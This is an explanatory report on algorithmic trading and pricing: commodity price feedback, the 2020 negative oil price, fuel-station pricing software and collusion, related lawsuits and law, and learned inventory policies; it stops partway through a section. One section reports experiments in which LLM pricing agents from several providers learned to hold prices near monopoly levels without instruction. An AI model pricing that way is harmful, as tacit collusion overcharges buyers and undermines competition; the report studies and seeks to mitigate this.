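Critics of automated trading often cite an estimate that 60 to 70% of commodity price changes are "self-generated". It comes from *Quantification of the high level of endogeneity and of structural regime shifts* (Filimonov, Bicchetti and colleagues, 2013), a discussion paper from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. The paper covers oil, corn, soybeans, wheat and sugar between 2005 and 2012, and uses a method that *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) introduced for US share-index futures.

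The method relies on a Hawkes process, a model that seismologists use for earthquake aftershocks. It treats some price changes as responses to outside events and the rest as aftershocks of earlier price changes. The expected rate of price changes at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ α e^(−(t − tᵢ)/τ),

where μ is the rate of changes caused by outside events and the sum runs over all earlier price changes, at times tᵢ. Each change raises the rate by α at first, and the effect fades over a time set by τ. On average, one change directly triggers n = ατ others.

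If α is 0.3 per second and τ is two seconds, then n is 0.6. One outside event triggers 0.6 further changes on average, those trigger 0.36, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, including the original event. Of these 2.5, 1.5 (60%) are triggered by earlier changes. n equals this self-generated share as long as n is below 1 and outside events arrive at a steady rate.

Filimonov and colleagues fitted this model to ten-minute windows of trading. They counted every change in the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer equally, whether it was one cent or one dollar, up or down, so the estimate does not mean that 60 to 70% of a rise in the price of wheat is artificial. The model also uses no data on news and infers outside events from the timing of price changes. If a drought report leads a miller to buy and a program splits the order into 50 parts, most of the resulting price changes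 may look self-generated.

They acknowledge that aftershocks could simply be traders working towards the right price, but argue that this process takes longer as n rises, which makes the market less efficient. That would be a real drawback, but in ten-minute windows the delay is a matter of seconds or minutes.

The claimed rise from a starting level of 20–30% in the early 2000s has weaker support than the later level, because reliable data begin only after each market went fully electronic. In those data, European sugar started at about 30%, when trading was thin, and Brent crude started at roughly 40% and climbed to 60% during 2006. For earlier years, Filimonov and colleagues assume that commodities were no more self-driven than share-index futures.

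Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud disputed the method's account of share-index futures, arguing that financial markets had operated with n close to 1 all along. If so, the apparent rise in n comes from the way the model measures memory, not from the spread of algorithms. Filimonov and Sornette replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues* (2013) that model-fitting errors had undermined this criticism, and they stood by their commodity results. The two sides disagree about technical choices, such as how long one price change can influence the next. The estimate is reasonable evidence that prices react to one another over short periods, but it cannot establish how much of that reaction is harmful or how much comes from algorithms.

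### Ranchers and grain farmers

Markets Media (2017) reported that farmers, dairy producers and ranchers complained that automated trading was making futures less useful to them. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, a campaign group, had made a similar case to the CFTC four years earlier (IATP, 2013). It cited the 60 to 70% estimate and argued that programs trading in milliseconds are too fast to account for news about supply and demand. It also questioned whether huge numbers of cancelled orders help hedgers find a fair price, and proposed a charge on cancellations.

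A brief price spike can do lasting harm to a hedger. Suppose a rancher sells a cattle contract covering 40,000 pounds to guard against a fall in price, and places a stop order to buy it back if the price rises three cents a pound. A spike triggers the order, and the price then drops back. The rancher has lost $1,200 and is no longer protected, though the day's closing price looks normal.

Defenders reply that competition between market-making programs makes hedging cheaper. If the gap between bids and offers in wheat narrows by a quarter of a cent a bushel, a trade that crosses it costs $12.50 less on a 5,000-bushel contract. These savings add up for a grain merchant who trades every day, but a farmer who trades twice a year would lose the equivalent of 20 of them, or $250, by buying one contract at a price five cents too high. Both sides could be right about their own experience. The CFTC's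 findings suggest that long-lasting spikes have not become more common, but they do not show how often small hedgers trade at prices distorted by very short ones. Giancarlo himself said that concerns remained about liquidity outside the most actively traded markets.

Some similar complaints are about speculation more than automation. Better Markets (2023), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, blamed excessive speculation for part of the rise in commodity prices around Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It cited a report that wheat futures rose so sharply that some grain elevators, which buy and store farmers' crops, stopped buying futures contracts from farmers. People can speculate without algorithms, so slowing down trading algorithms would not necessarily have helped those farmers.

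### Oil below zero

On 20 April 2020, the price of the main US crude oil contract fell below zero for the first time since trading began in 1983. The contract for May delivery opened at $17.73 a barrel and settled at −$37.63, so a trader who sold at that price paid the buyer $37,630 per contract to take it over. *Trading in NYMEX WTI Crude Oil Futures Contract* (2020), a CFTC staff report, examines that day.

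Much of the explanation is that storage was scarce. The pandemic had cut demand for oil faster than producers cut supply. Anyone still holding the contract when it expired on 21 April had to take delivery of oil at Cushing, Oklahoma. Tanks there were about 76% full, and press reports suggested that other customers had reserved most or all of the remaining space. A buyer with nowhere to store the oil might reasonably pay to avoid receiving it.

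An unusually large number of traders were in this situation. At the start of the day, 108,593 contracts remained open, 69% more than the average at that stage over the previous year. Producers and merchants, who are best placed to handle physical oil, held only 14.7% of large traders' commitments to take delivery, compared with an average of 52.5%. Traders closed about 95,000 contracts in one session, more than twice the usual number.

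The contract's pricing rules may also have mattered. Most trading had moved to the June contract, so the exchange set May's official price from trades made between 2:28 and 2:30 p.m. in the price difference between the two months. Earlier in the day, many traders had agreed to buy or sell at whatever the official price turned out to be, give or take up to ten cents. A trader who had agreed to buy 100 contracts this way, and sold 100 during the day at $5, would have made about $4.3 million when the official price came out at −$37.63. Such a trader gains from a lower official price and helps to lower it by selling beforehand, which can be done without an algorithm. CFTC staff did not assess whether anybody had traded improperly.

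The price of the May contract reached zero at 2:08 and was close to −$40 twenty minutes later. More than 30 automatic trading pauses that day did not prevent the fall. The order book had been thinning for days. During the two minutes that determined the official price, traders and their programs made 1,157 changes to the May order book, compared with 22,077 in the same two minutes of the previous trading day. The pauses and the move to the June contract explain some of that drop. Still, if algorithms made the fall worse, they may have done so by leaving the market rather than by placing too many orders.

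Traders exchanged about 15 times as many June contracts as May contracts that day on the same exchange, and the June price stayed above zero. The May contract also recovered, settling at $10.01 on its final day. This suggests the approaching delivery deadline was to blame more than a general failure of automated trading. But CFTC staff did not separate automated from manual orders or name a root cause, so their inquiry does not establish whether algorithms contributed.

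The price affected people well beyond those trading that contract. Two price indexes that Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq use for oil sold to the United States also went negative, because they follow the US futures price closely.

### How much firms leave to AI

An execution algorithm may send thousands of orders without anyone reviewing them, but a person has usually chosen the quantity, the time limit and the worst acceptable price. An AI trading unsupervised would also decide what to buy, how much to risk and when to change strategy. BCG regards this as theoretical in commodity trading. It places leading European utilities, some oil companies and a few large merchants one stage behind the most advanced firms. Their software updates prices, risks and trading plans in real time.

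BCG advises companies on adopting this kind of technology, so it benefits if trading firms worry about falling behind. It reports that technology often makes up 20 to 25% of leading firms' costs, and it warns of a widening gap between them and other firms. Those claims deserve more caution than its view that trading is not yet fully autonomous, which does less to sell its services. BCG also concedes that many firms would still gain from simpler automation before trying anything more advanced. Even so, its grades are its own judgements, and trading firms have good commercial reasons to keep the details of their systems secret.

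## Can pricing software raise fuel prices without an agreement between sellers?

How much a filling station can charge depends on what the station across the road charges. If the two owners agree to keep prices up, they have formed a cartel, which competition law forbids. But they may also keep prices high without contact, because each expects the other to match a price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it leads to a supracompetitive price, meaning one higher than independent competition would produce. Pricing software may make tacit collusion easier, since it can track rivals' prices all day and respond within minutes.

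### Why quick reactions can keep prices high

Suppose two stations sell identical petrol at the same price, with a margin of 10 cents a litre, and split the customers equally. Each earns an average of 5 cents for every litre that local drivers buy. If one station slightly undercuts the other, it wins every customer and earns almost 10 cents a litre until the rival reacts. The rival then cuts its price too, and competition permanently eliminates both margins.

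Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the owner values later profit. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of one cent earned a period from now. Matching the rival's price for ever is worth

5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5/(1 − δ).

Undercutting earns 10 in each of the k periods before the rival reacts, which is worth 10(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Matching is at least as profitable if

δᵏ ≥ 1/2.

If each period is an hour and the rival's manager checks prices once a day, k is 24 and δ must be at least 0.97. If the rival's software reacts within an hour, k is 1 and a δ of 0.5 is enough. Quick reactions can therefore make a high price worth keeping even for a very impatient seller.

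Interest alone does not make sellers that impatient. At 5% a year, undercutting would be profitable only if the rival took more than 14 years to react, so even a rival without software would be quick enough. But sellers may have other reasons to undercut. A manager's bonus may depend on this month's sales, and price wars usually end. Suppose both stations return to the high price after a price war of T periods. Ignoring interest, undercutting gains 5 cents a period for the k periods before the rival reacts, then costs 5 cents a period for T periods, so it is profitable whenever k is greater than T. The threat of a one-day price war would therefore not deter a cut if the rival took three days to react, but it would if the rival reacted in ten minutes, before many drivers had noticed the lower price.

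This calculation shows that a high price can last, but not how two competing stations would reach it. One station has to raise its price first and lose customers until the other follows. Software also reduces this loss, because a station can reverse a failed increase within minutes.

Software may also lower prices, or raise them without collusion. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) review theoretical work on both effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Miklós-Thal and Tucker showed that better demand forecasts can tempt a seller to cut its price when it would otherwise have held it. Brown and MacKay showed that prices can rise without collusion when firms choose pricing algorithms instead of individual prices. A seller has less reason to cut its price if it knows a rival's program will match every cut.

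### Programs that learn to charge more

In 2020 Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple learning programs would discover such a strategy for themselves. They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of estimated long-run profits. Each entry, Q(s, p), is the estimate for charging price p in situation s, where the situation might be the prices both sellers charged last time. After each period the program updates one entry:

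new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation).

The learning rate α determines how much the latest result counts. With α at 0.1 and δ at 0.95, an old estimate of 4.00, a profit of 0.30 and a best next estimate of 4.20 give a new estimate of 4.03. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. It has no built-in model of demand and no instruction to cooperate.

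Two such programs competed in a simulated market in which each unit cost 1 to supply. Seller 1's share of potential customers was

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

where the final 1 stands for people who buy from neither seller. The competitive price in this market is about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about 1.93. The formula gives these profits per period:

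| Price of seller 1 | Price of seller 2 | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.66 | 1.93 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

A seller that undercuts the monopoly price gains less than 0.08 for one period, then loses more than 0.11 in each period of competitive pricing that follows. Even a short price war therefore makes the cut unprofitable.

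The programs learned to charge prices above the competitive level, as Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. They also learned to answer a price cut with their own and then return to the high price. This response is important evidence because high prices alone might only mean that the programs had never learned that undercutting is profitable.

Other researchers suspect that prices in some experiments only look collusive. Lee cites work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues, who showed that too little experimentation can produce such prices. Asker and colleagues found that prices depend on the program's design, in particular on whether it also learns from the profits that other prices would have earned. Q-learning is also slow, and a real filling station would lose money and customers if it tried random prices for as long as a simulated seller can.

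### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without this training, because it has already learned about business from text. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had designed. Each agent set a price in every one of 300 periods, using its own notes and the results of the previous 100 periods. The agents could see each other's past prices but had no other contact. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the experiment in detail.

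Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each of two instructions. Both told the agents to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. One also told them to avoid actions that undermine profitability, while the other encouraged them to experiment and noted that pricing below the competitor can increase sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both, and the instruction about protecting profitability brought total profits closer to those of a monopoly.

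To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset some markets to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war. The agent then set a higher price than it had the first time. Changing the notes therefore affected the price, but this does not establish that a model's notes normally show how it chose a price.

Garra repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the instruction about protecting profitability, 76% of markets ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the instruction that mentioned undercutting, the average price was below the competitive level. An innocently worded instruction could therefore raise a retailer's prices, but the size of the increase depends on the model.

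A warning in the instructions lowered Garra's prices, but they stayed above the competitive level. Subtracting expected damages from the agents' profits, in proportion to the overcharge, brought prices close to that level. Adding another active seller had the largest effect. The results suggest that reducing what sellers gain from high prices works better than adding a warning to their software's instructions, although they come from a single inexpensive model in a very simple market.

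### Sellers that differ

Most of these experiments pair identical programs, but neighbouring stations may buy software from different companies and pursue different goals. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether high prices survive such differences. Their main experiments used versions of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. They told one agent to maximise profit over a shorter time and restricted another's access to rivals' past prices.

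| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data, one with less | 7% |
| A larger model and a smaller one, both patient | 21% |
| A patient language model and a Q-learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

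The two-station formula helps to explain the drop when sellers differ in patience or data. A short-sighted seller has a low δ, so it may undercut even when its rival would not. A seller that cannot see rivals' prices may take longer to notice a cut, which makes k larger for any rival considering one. A difference in model size affects neither δ nor k. In markets where model sizes differed, the larger model settled on a high price and the smaller one followed.

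Lee's study gives less reason to expect that a variety of software will protect buyers. It placed four sellers in each market and used the cheapest models from four providers, with their reasoning set to the minimum. Every agent had the same instruction and the same data. Lee measured collusion as

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

so that 0 means competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. When all four sellers ran the same model, Claude reached 0.79, Gemini 0.72 and DeepSeek 0.24. GPT markets captured none of the extra profit, but only because their prices drifted so high that too many customers left.

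Markets that mixed models were on average no less collusive than markets with one model. Gemini usually started with the highest price, and markets that included it became more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. Claude started lower and cut its price when its rivals did, so it had the opposite effect. Only the market with one seller from each provider was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

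The seller that raised the price did not gain the most. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept its price high while others charged a few cents less and took its customers. A regulator who penalised only the firm whose software pushed the price up could therefore miss the firm that profited most.

These findings are compatible with those of Keppo and colleagues, who varied the agents' goals and the information available to them, whereas Lee changed only the model. Having several software vendors in a market may therefore do little to prevent higher prices if all of them aim for long-run profit and receive the same price data.

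The number of sellers also matters. When three rivals in Lee's market charge the monopoly price, a seller that undercuts them raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 for one period. Under competitive pricing it would earn 0.08. It gains slightly more from the cut than it loses in one period of competition, so deterring it takes a longer price war than in the market with two sellers. But Keppo and colleagues found a larger price rise with three agents than with two, so adding a seller does not always reduce the price rise.

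These simulated sellers had no loyal customers, no shop to fill and no missed deliveries. The experiments show that software can learn to avoid competition, but only data from actual filling stations can show whether this happens in practice.

### Margins at German filling stations

German fuel stations must report their price changes to a public database, and Assad and colleagues used these data to study what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. One product, from the Danish company a2i Systems, used past sales, competitors' prices and conditions such as the weather to find the most profitable price. It then used the resulting sales to improve its next choice. Owners could also give it other goals, such as keeping their market share.

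The database does not record who bought the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from changes in stations' pricing behaviour. They tracked how often each station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each measure, they looked for the week of the sharpest change. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two measures changed sharply within eight weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test, and most of the changes occurred in mid-2017.

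A station might buy software just as its business is changing for other reasons, so comparing adopters with other stations may not isolate the software's effect. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on decisions by the brands' head offices, which were unlikely to depend on conditions at any one station. A head office had probably supported the purchase if a large share of its brand's stations adopted at about the same time.

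In the 2020 working paper, adoption raised a station's average margin by 0.7 cents a litre, or about 9%. Margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode area. In areas with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted, but rose by 2.2 cents a litre, or 28%, when both did, which adds €1.10 to the margin on a 50-litre tank.

This contrast is stronger evidence than the 9% figure. If margins had risen only because the software forecast demand better, or because the brands that bought it had also decided to charge more everywhere, they should have risen at stations without competitors too. The results fit the two-station example, in which a station gains from a high price only if its rival also keeps its price high. A human rival may react too late to punish a price cut or may keep undercutting, so the station with the software has to compete.

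Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs gradually learned not to compete. The delay fits that explanation, but managers might also have taken a year to trust the software and stop correcting its prices. The study has no direct evidence of how the programs set prices, or of illegal conduct by any company.

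The size of the effect is uncertain. Assad and colleagues' estimates were about five times as large when they used local broadband quality instead of head-office decisions to isolate the effect of adoption. The summary of the published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues' *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives no percentages, but it reports the same pattern and adds that in areas with three stations, margins rose only if all three adopted. Plaintiffs in the California lawsuit discussed below attribute higher figures to the study, 15% for an average adopter and 38% where two competing stations both adopted.

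### A different result in Sweden

Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, had data that the German study lacked on which algorithm each Swedish station used, and when, from 2021 to 2023. Only a handful of stations used AI. After they adopted it, they changed prices much more often, and their margins were somewhat lower on average. They charged relatively more during the afternoon peak in demand.

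A lower average margin does not necessarily mean that drivers paid less. Suppose a station with a constant margin of 10 cents per litre switches to 8 cents for half of its opening hours and 11 cents for the rest. Its average margin over the day falls to 9.5 cents, but if it sells 70% of its fuel in the 11-cent hours, it earns an average of 10.1 cents per litre sold.

The two studies could be consistent because so few Swedish stations used AI. Most of those stations probably competed with stations that did not use it, and in Germany margins did not rise in that situation either. The Swedish result would contradict the German one only if margins also failed to rise where all competing stations used AI, which is hard to determine from so few stations.

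AI may also have had less competition to remove in Sweden, if stations there were already matching one another's prices automatically. Simpler software that follows written rules was widespread, and three of the four major chains obtained it from outside suppliers. Friberg's comparison of stations with a single nearby competitor suggests that algorithms there responded to price cuts faster than people did. A fixed rule such as "match the station across the road within five minutes" is enough to make undercutting unprofitable, so a regulator that looked only for learning systems could miss it.

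The results may also differ partly because the studies used different methods to identify adopters. Friberg observed the software directly, whereas Assad and colleagues may have counted some stations as adopters that had changed their pricing for another reason. Such errors would usually hide an effect rather than create one, unless the other change also raised margins. The German study is good evidence that software can raise margins where all local rivals use it, but given the Swedish results, we shouldn't assume that every station with AI charges more.

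### The case against Kalibrate

Competition law generally targets agreements, and two owners who fix a price over the phone have clearly made one. There may be no agreement if their pricing programs separately learn to match each other's prices. Many real cases fall between these two because competitors buy their software from the same company.

The California class action mentioned earlier will test such a case. On 22 June 2026, three drivers sued the software company Knowledge Support Systems, which trades as Kalibrate, and fuel retailers including Marathon, BP, 7-Eleven, Circle K, Walmart and Albertsons. Economides' complaint, *Joel Casciani, Paola Hartman, and Crystal Turnbough vs. Knowledge Support Systems, Inc*, sets out the drivers' claims. The retailers operate more than 1,700 stations, about a tenth of the state's total, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims AI helped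 drive up California gas prices* (2026).

The drivers allege that retailers gave Kalibrate confidential data on their costs and sales, and that its software used the combined data to keep prices high across each area. Station owners can override the software, but the complaint cites marketing material in which Kalibrate said its customers left as much as 90% of pricing decisions to the software.

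One allegation concerns "restorations", in which nearly all the stations in an area raise their prices sharply at about the same time. According to the complaint, the software's screen has a section for market-wide price changes, with options to "initiate change" or "follow restoration". If that is accurate, Kalibrate expected its customers to take part in general price rises, but this does not establish that they agreed on any. A station owner could follow a rise after seeing a nearby station's posted price, and fuel prices in many places moved in such cycles long before AI.

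A central question is therefore whether the software pooled confidential data. Kalibrate has said that its pricing for each customer is "exclusively based on data entered by that individual customer". Economides disputes this, citing advertisements that promised "complete visibility on your competitors" and demonstrations that allegedly showed rivals' private sales figures. Companies may exaggerate in advertisements, so Kalibrate's internal records and code would be much better evidence.

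The drivers put the average overcharge at about 6 cents a gallon, rising to 30 cents where many stations use the software. Californians buy about 13.4 billion gallons a year, so each extra cent a gallon statewide would cost them $134 million a year. Economides derived the 6 and 30 cent figures from the German study and adjusted them to California's high fuel prices, rather than measuring California prices directly. The largest rise in the 2020 working paper, 2.2 euro cents a litre, is only about 8 euro cents a gallon, and a station's margin need not grow in proportion to the price of oil.

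Another reason the German study fits the complaint poorly is that it found higher margins only where every local station had adopted pricing software, at least in areas with two or three stations. In the California areas listed in the complaint, the named retailers control between 26% and 41% of stations. Their rivals may also use Kalibrate, which keeps most of its customer list confidential, but the drivers would have to show that they do.

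The complaint also alleges that prices at one Albertsons site rose by 3 to 4 cents a gallon soon after the site adopted the software, and that TravelCenters, a chain owned by BP, told investors its margins had increased by more than a dollar a gallon at certain sites. A Kalibrate brochure gave an example in which a station sold 2.2% less fuel but earned $587 more a week. Any of these results could come from coordination, or from software that found places where drivers would tolerate a higher price, which a single seller may lawfully charge. Comparing these sites with similar stations nearby that did not adopt the software would help to distinguish the two.

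The defendants declined to comment or did not immediately respond when the case was filed (Stempel, *BP, Marathon, 7-Eleven, Walmart sued for allegedly using AI*). Kalibrate also did not reply to the Associated Press (Rico, *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says*, 2026). The claims remain allegations, as news coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling on them. Canada's Competition Bureau (2024) has been investigating Kalibrate separately. When it obtained a court order for the company's records in July 2024, it said it had reached no conclusion of wrongdoing.

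### What California's law covers

The drivers rely on Assembly Bill 325 (AB 325), which amended California's main competition law, the Cartwright Act, from 1 January 2026. The bill defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method, including software, that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or commercial term. This definition covers even programs that only recommend prices, and it does not limit competitors' data to confidential data. Popular Information's *Gas stations are using AI to inflate prices, new lawsuit alleges* quotes it in full.

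A firm breaks this provision only if it uses or distributes such an algorithm as part of a contract, trust or conspiracy to restrain trade. If two stations bought the same program and it read only the prices on their signs, the program would probably meet the definition, but a court would still have to find that the owners had joined in an unlawful arrangement. If each station wrote its own program, and the two programs learned to match each other as in the laboratory, there might not even be a common algorithm.

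Supporters and opponents of the bill agreed that price-fixing was already illegal, but supporters wanted to make clear that companies could not escape liability by leaving it to software. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill used vague terms and would ban "extremely common tools", according to the Daily Journal. The bill's requirement of an unlawful arrangement partly addresses that objection, but a retailer may still find it hard to know how much reliance on a shared supplier a court would treat as an agreement.

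In an earlier case, the US Department of Justice accused RealPage in 2024 of collecting private information from competing landlords and using it in software that recommends apartment rents. The department later settled in exchange for what Popular Information calls modest changes to how the software operates, while ten states continued their own litigation. The settlement did not decide whether the conduct was illegal, so it gives the court in California no ruling to follow. It does show that officials can demand changes to what data a pricing program uses without first proving how the program reached each price.

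### Germany's noon rule

Germany regulated the timing of price changes instead of pricing software. As described earlier, stations there have been allowed to raise prices only at noon since April 2026. This limit applies whether a person or a program sets the prices, and enforcing it doesn't require proof of an agreement between sellers.

The change made prices much easier to follow. Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, compared prices at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after it. Prices went from peaking seven or eight times a day to peaking once. Fuel became cheapest between about seven in the morning and noon, so drivers with a choice knew when to fill up.

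But the average margin on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, or about €2.50 to €3 on a 50-litre tank. Smaller and independent stations had a slightly larger increase than the big brands. For diesel, the estimated rise was 2 to 3 cents and not statistically significant. That estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 3 cents to a rise of about 7, so it doesn't rule out a harmful effect.

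The rule took effect at every German station on the same day, so Jung and colleagues had no similar stations without the rule to compare them with. They adjusted for wholesale prices and holidays, but the war in the Middle East was disrupting the market at the time. Station prices often fall more slowly than wholesale prices, which can raise margins for a while without any change in the law. The effect was also strongest immediately after the rule began, so the first two weeks may overstate its lasting cost.

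The rule could nevertheless plausibly raise margins. A station that cuts its price at one o'clock cannot raise it again until noon the next day, even if its costs increase or the cut attracts few customers. It therefore has a reason to set a high price at noon and cut it cautiously. In the two-station example, a slower response or a shorter price war would encourage undercutting, but the rule produces neither. It leaves k unchanged, because software can still match a cut within minutes, and it can lengthen T, because a price war that starts in the afternoon cannot end until the next day.

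Austria has had a similar rule since 2011, and studies of its effect on average prices are inconclusive. Unlike Germany, which publishes every station's prices, Austria publishes only those of the cheaper half of stations, which gives each station a reason to stay in that half.

The German government's first evaluation of the noon rule later found that fuel had probably not become cheaper, though prices were steadier over the day, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*. By September the upper house of parliament was considering abolishing the rule, as ntv reported in *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026). In December the governing coalition apparently planned to end it at the turn of the year, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Regelung an Tankstellen* (2026).

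## How do automated systems decide what to stock?

Ordering programs have to choose a quantity before anyone knows how much customers will want. Many use formulas that are decades old. In the past few years, some very large retailers have begun to replace the formulas with neural networks trained on past sales.

### Too little or too much

Suppose a shop orders a product once for a single day. Each unit it is short costs it €4 in lost profit (the underage cost), and each unit left over costs it €1 (the overage cost). Let P be the probability that the planned stock will cover demand. One more unit then has an expected value of

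4 × (1 − P) − 1 × P.

This is positive as long as P is below 0.8, so the shop should keep adding units until the chance of covering demand reaches 80%. In general, the best stock level is the one at which

P = underage cost / (underage cost + overage cost).

This fraction is the critical ratio. With costs of 4 and 1 it is 0.8, so the shop should expect to run short on one day in five even if the program makes no mistakes.

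Most firms order repeatedly and wait for each delivery, so they use a base-stock level, a target for stock on hand plus stock on order. Each new order fills the gap between the target and the current total. Suppose a warehouse has daily demand that averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 20. Its program reviews the stock every four days, and the lead time between order and delivery is five days. If the program orders today, its next order goes out in four days and arrives five days later, so today's total, including the new order, has to last nine days.

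Average demand over nine days is 900. The standard deviation grows more slowly, because busy and quiet days partly cancel out. If demand on one day does not depend on the day before, it is 20 × √9 = 60. For bell-shaped demand, 80% of outcomes fall below the average plus 0.84 standard deviations, so the target is

900 + 0.84 × 60 ≈ 950.

With 700 units on hand and on order, the program orders 250. The target rises with the cost of running short:

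| Cost per missing unit | Cost per leftover unit | Critical ratio | Stock above average demand | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | €1 | 0.50 | 0 | 900 |
| €4 | €1 | 0.80 | 50 | 950 |
| €19 | €1 | 0.95 | 99 | 999 |
| €99 | €1 | 0.99 | 140 | 1,040 |

Cutting the chance of running short from 20% to 5% takes 49 extra units, and cutting it by only four more points, to 1%, takes another 41.

### Where the formula goes wrong

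The formula needs a good estimate of demand, but a shop's records show sales. If 100 people want a product and the shelf holds 80, the shop records 80 sales. A program that treats this figure as demand will order too little next time, and may then record even fewer sales.

An online retailer can partly correct for this, because people still look at products that are out of stock. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes how Amazon uses page views to do this. If a tenth of visitors normally buy a product, and 300 people view its page while it is unavailable, the program adds 30 units to recorded sales.

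Lost sales also make the target less accurate, because its calculation assumes that customers who find an item out of stock will wait for the next delivery. Madeka and colleagues cite surveys in which only 15 to 23% of customers were willing to wait. If the warehouse is empty for a day, most of that day's demand of about 100 units disappears, but the target still includes stock for it. When lead times are long, ordering the same quantity every period can work better than a base-stock rule.

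Lead times vary too. If the lead time in the example has a standard deviation of one day, the standard deviation of demand over the whole period rises from 60 to √(60² + 100²) ≈ 117, and the target rises from 950 to about 998. Real deliveries are more complicated. According to *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2024), one order often arrives in several shipments, a supplier may send 75 units when the retailer ordered 100, and ordering software may round a quantity up to meet the supplier's minimum.

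Promotions cause the largest errors. If a discount triples sales on three of the next nine days, average demand over the period is 1,500 units. A program that uses past averages would still order 250 units, but the warehouse needs at least 800.

### Amazon's learned policy

Retailers have traditionally dealt with these problems by forecasting demand and then feeding the forecast into an ordering rule. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, point out that firms usually tune the forecast for accuracy rather than for the quality of the resulting orders. With the costs above, an order 50 units too small costs four times as much as one 50 units too large, but an ordinary accuracy measure may count the two errors equally. The alternative is to train one network to choose orders directly from the available data.

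Madeka and colleagues trained their neural network in a simulator built from past data on about 80,000 products. The simulator replays past demand, prices and purchase costs, and calculates what stock and sales would have been with different orders. This method is valid only if the retailer's orders do not affect demand or prices. Each week the network sets an order for each product, and the simulator adds up revenue minus purchase costs.

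Madeka and colleagues trained the network by differentiating the simulator, which is possible because it consists of simple arithmetic. A computer calculates how total profit would change if each of the network's parameters rose slightly, then adjusts all of them in the direction that raises profit. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead try different orders at random and compare the results.

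Suppose a product costs €12 and sells for €20. Stocking one more unit adds €8 to profit if it sells and subtracts €12 if it never does. Over many cases, these gains and losses cancel out when the original stock would have been enough 40% of the time. This is the critical ratio, 8/(8 + 12), which the network reaches through training without anyone supplying the formula. The network can also account for holidays, page views and deliveries on their way. In similar experiments, Maggiar and colleagues found that trained networks reproduced other known features of good policies, such as ordering less when stock is higher.

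In a simulated test on later data, the learned policy earned 79% of what a policy with perfect knowledge of the future would have earned. The standard formula earned 65%. A simple adjustment for lead times raised that to 74%, nearly two-thirds of the way to the learned policy's result.

Amazon then ran a real trial with 10,000 products over 26 weeks, randomly assigning each to the learned policy or the existing system. The learned policy cut inventory by about 12%, give or take 6 points, with no statistically significant change in revenue. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the policy caused the reduction. The revenue result is weaker, because a small loss could have gone undetected. Also, when a product sells out, some customers buy a substitute that may be in the other group, so the groups can affect each other.

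Andaz and colleagues, also at Amazon, later reported that trial again with a slightly different estimate, along with two more randomised trials. For the new trials, they trained the policy in a simulator that included split and incomplete deliveries.

| Change compared with the existing system | First trial | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Sales | Not significant | +3.4% | +1.8% |
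| Revenue minus purchase costs | Not significant | +3.5% | +2.7% |

The first policy reduced stock without detectably increasing the quantity it was trained to increase. The later policies did increase that quantity, but they held more stock. The measure does not deduct storage costs separately, so the benefit in the second trial may be smaller than 3.5%. Simulations for the third trial had predicted about the same inventory as under the existing system, so the extra 3.3% gives some idea of the simulator's error.

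### Alibaba's learned policy

Alibaba has gone further and uses a single network to order all the products it sells itself on Tmall, its online shopping platform. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which handles more than 100,000 products at about 20 main warehouses.

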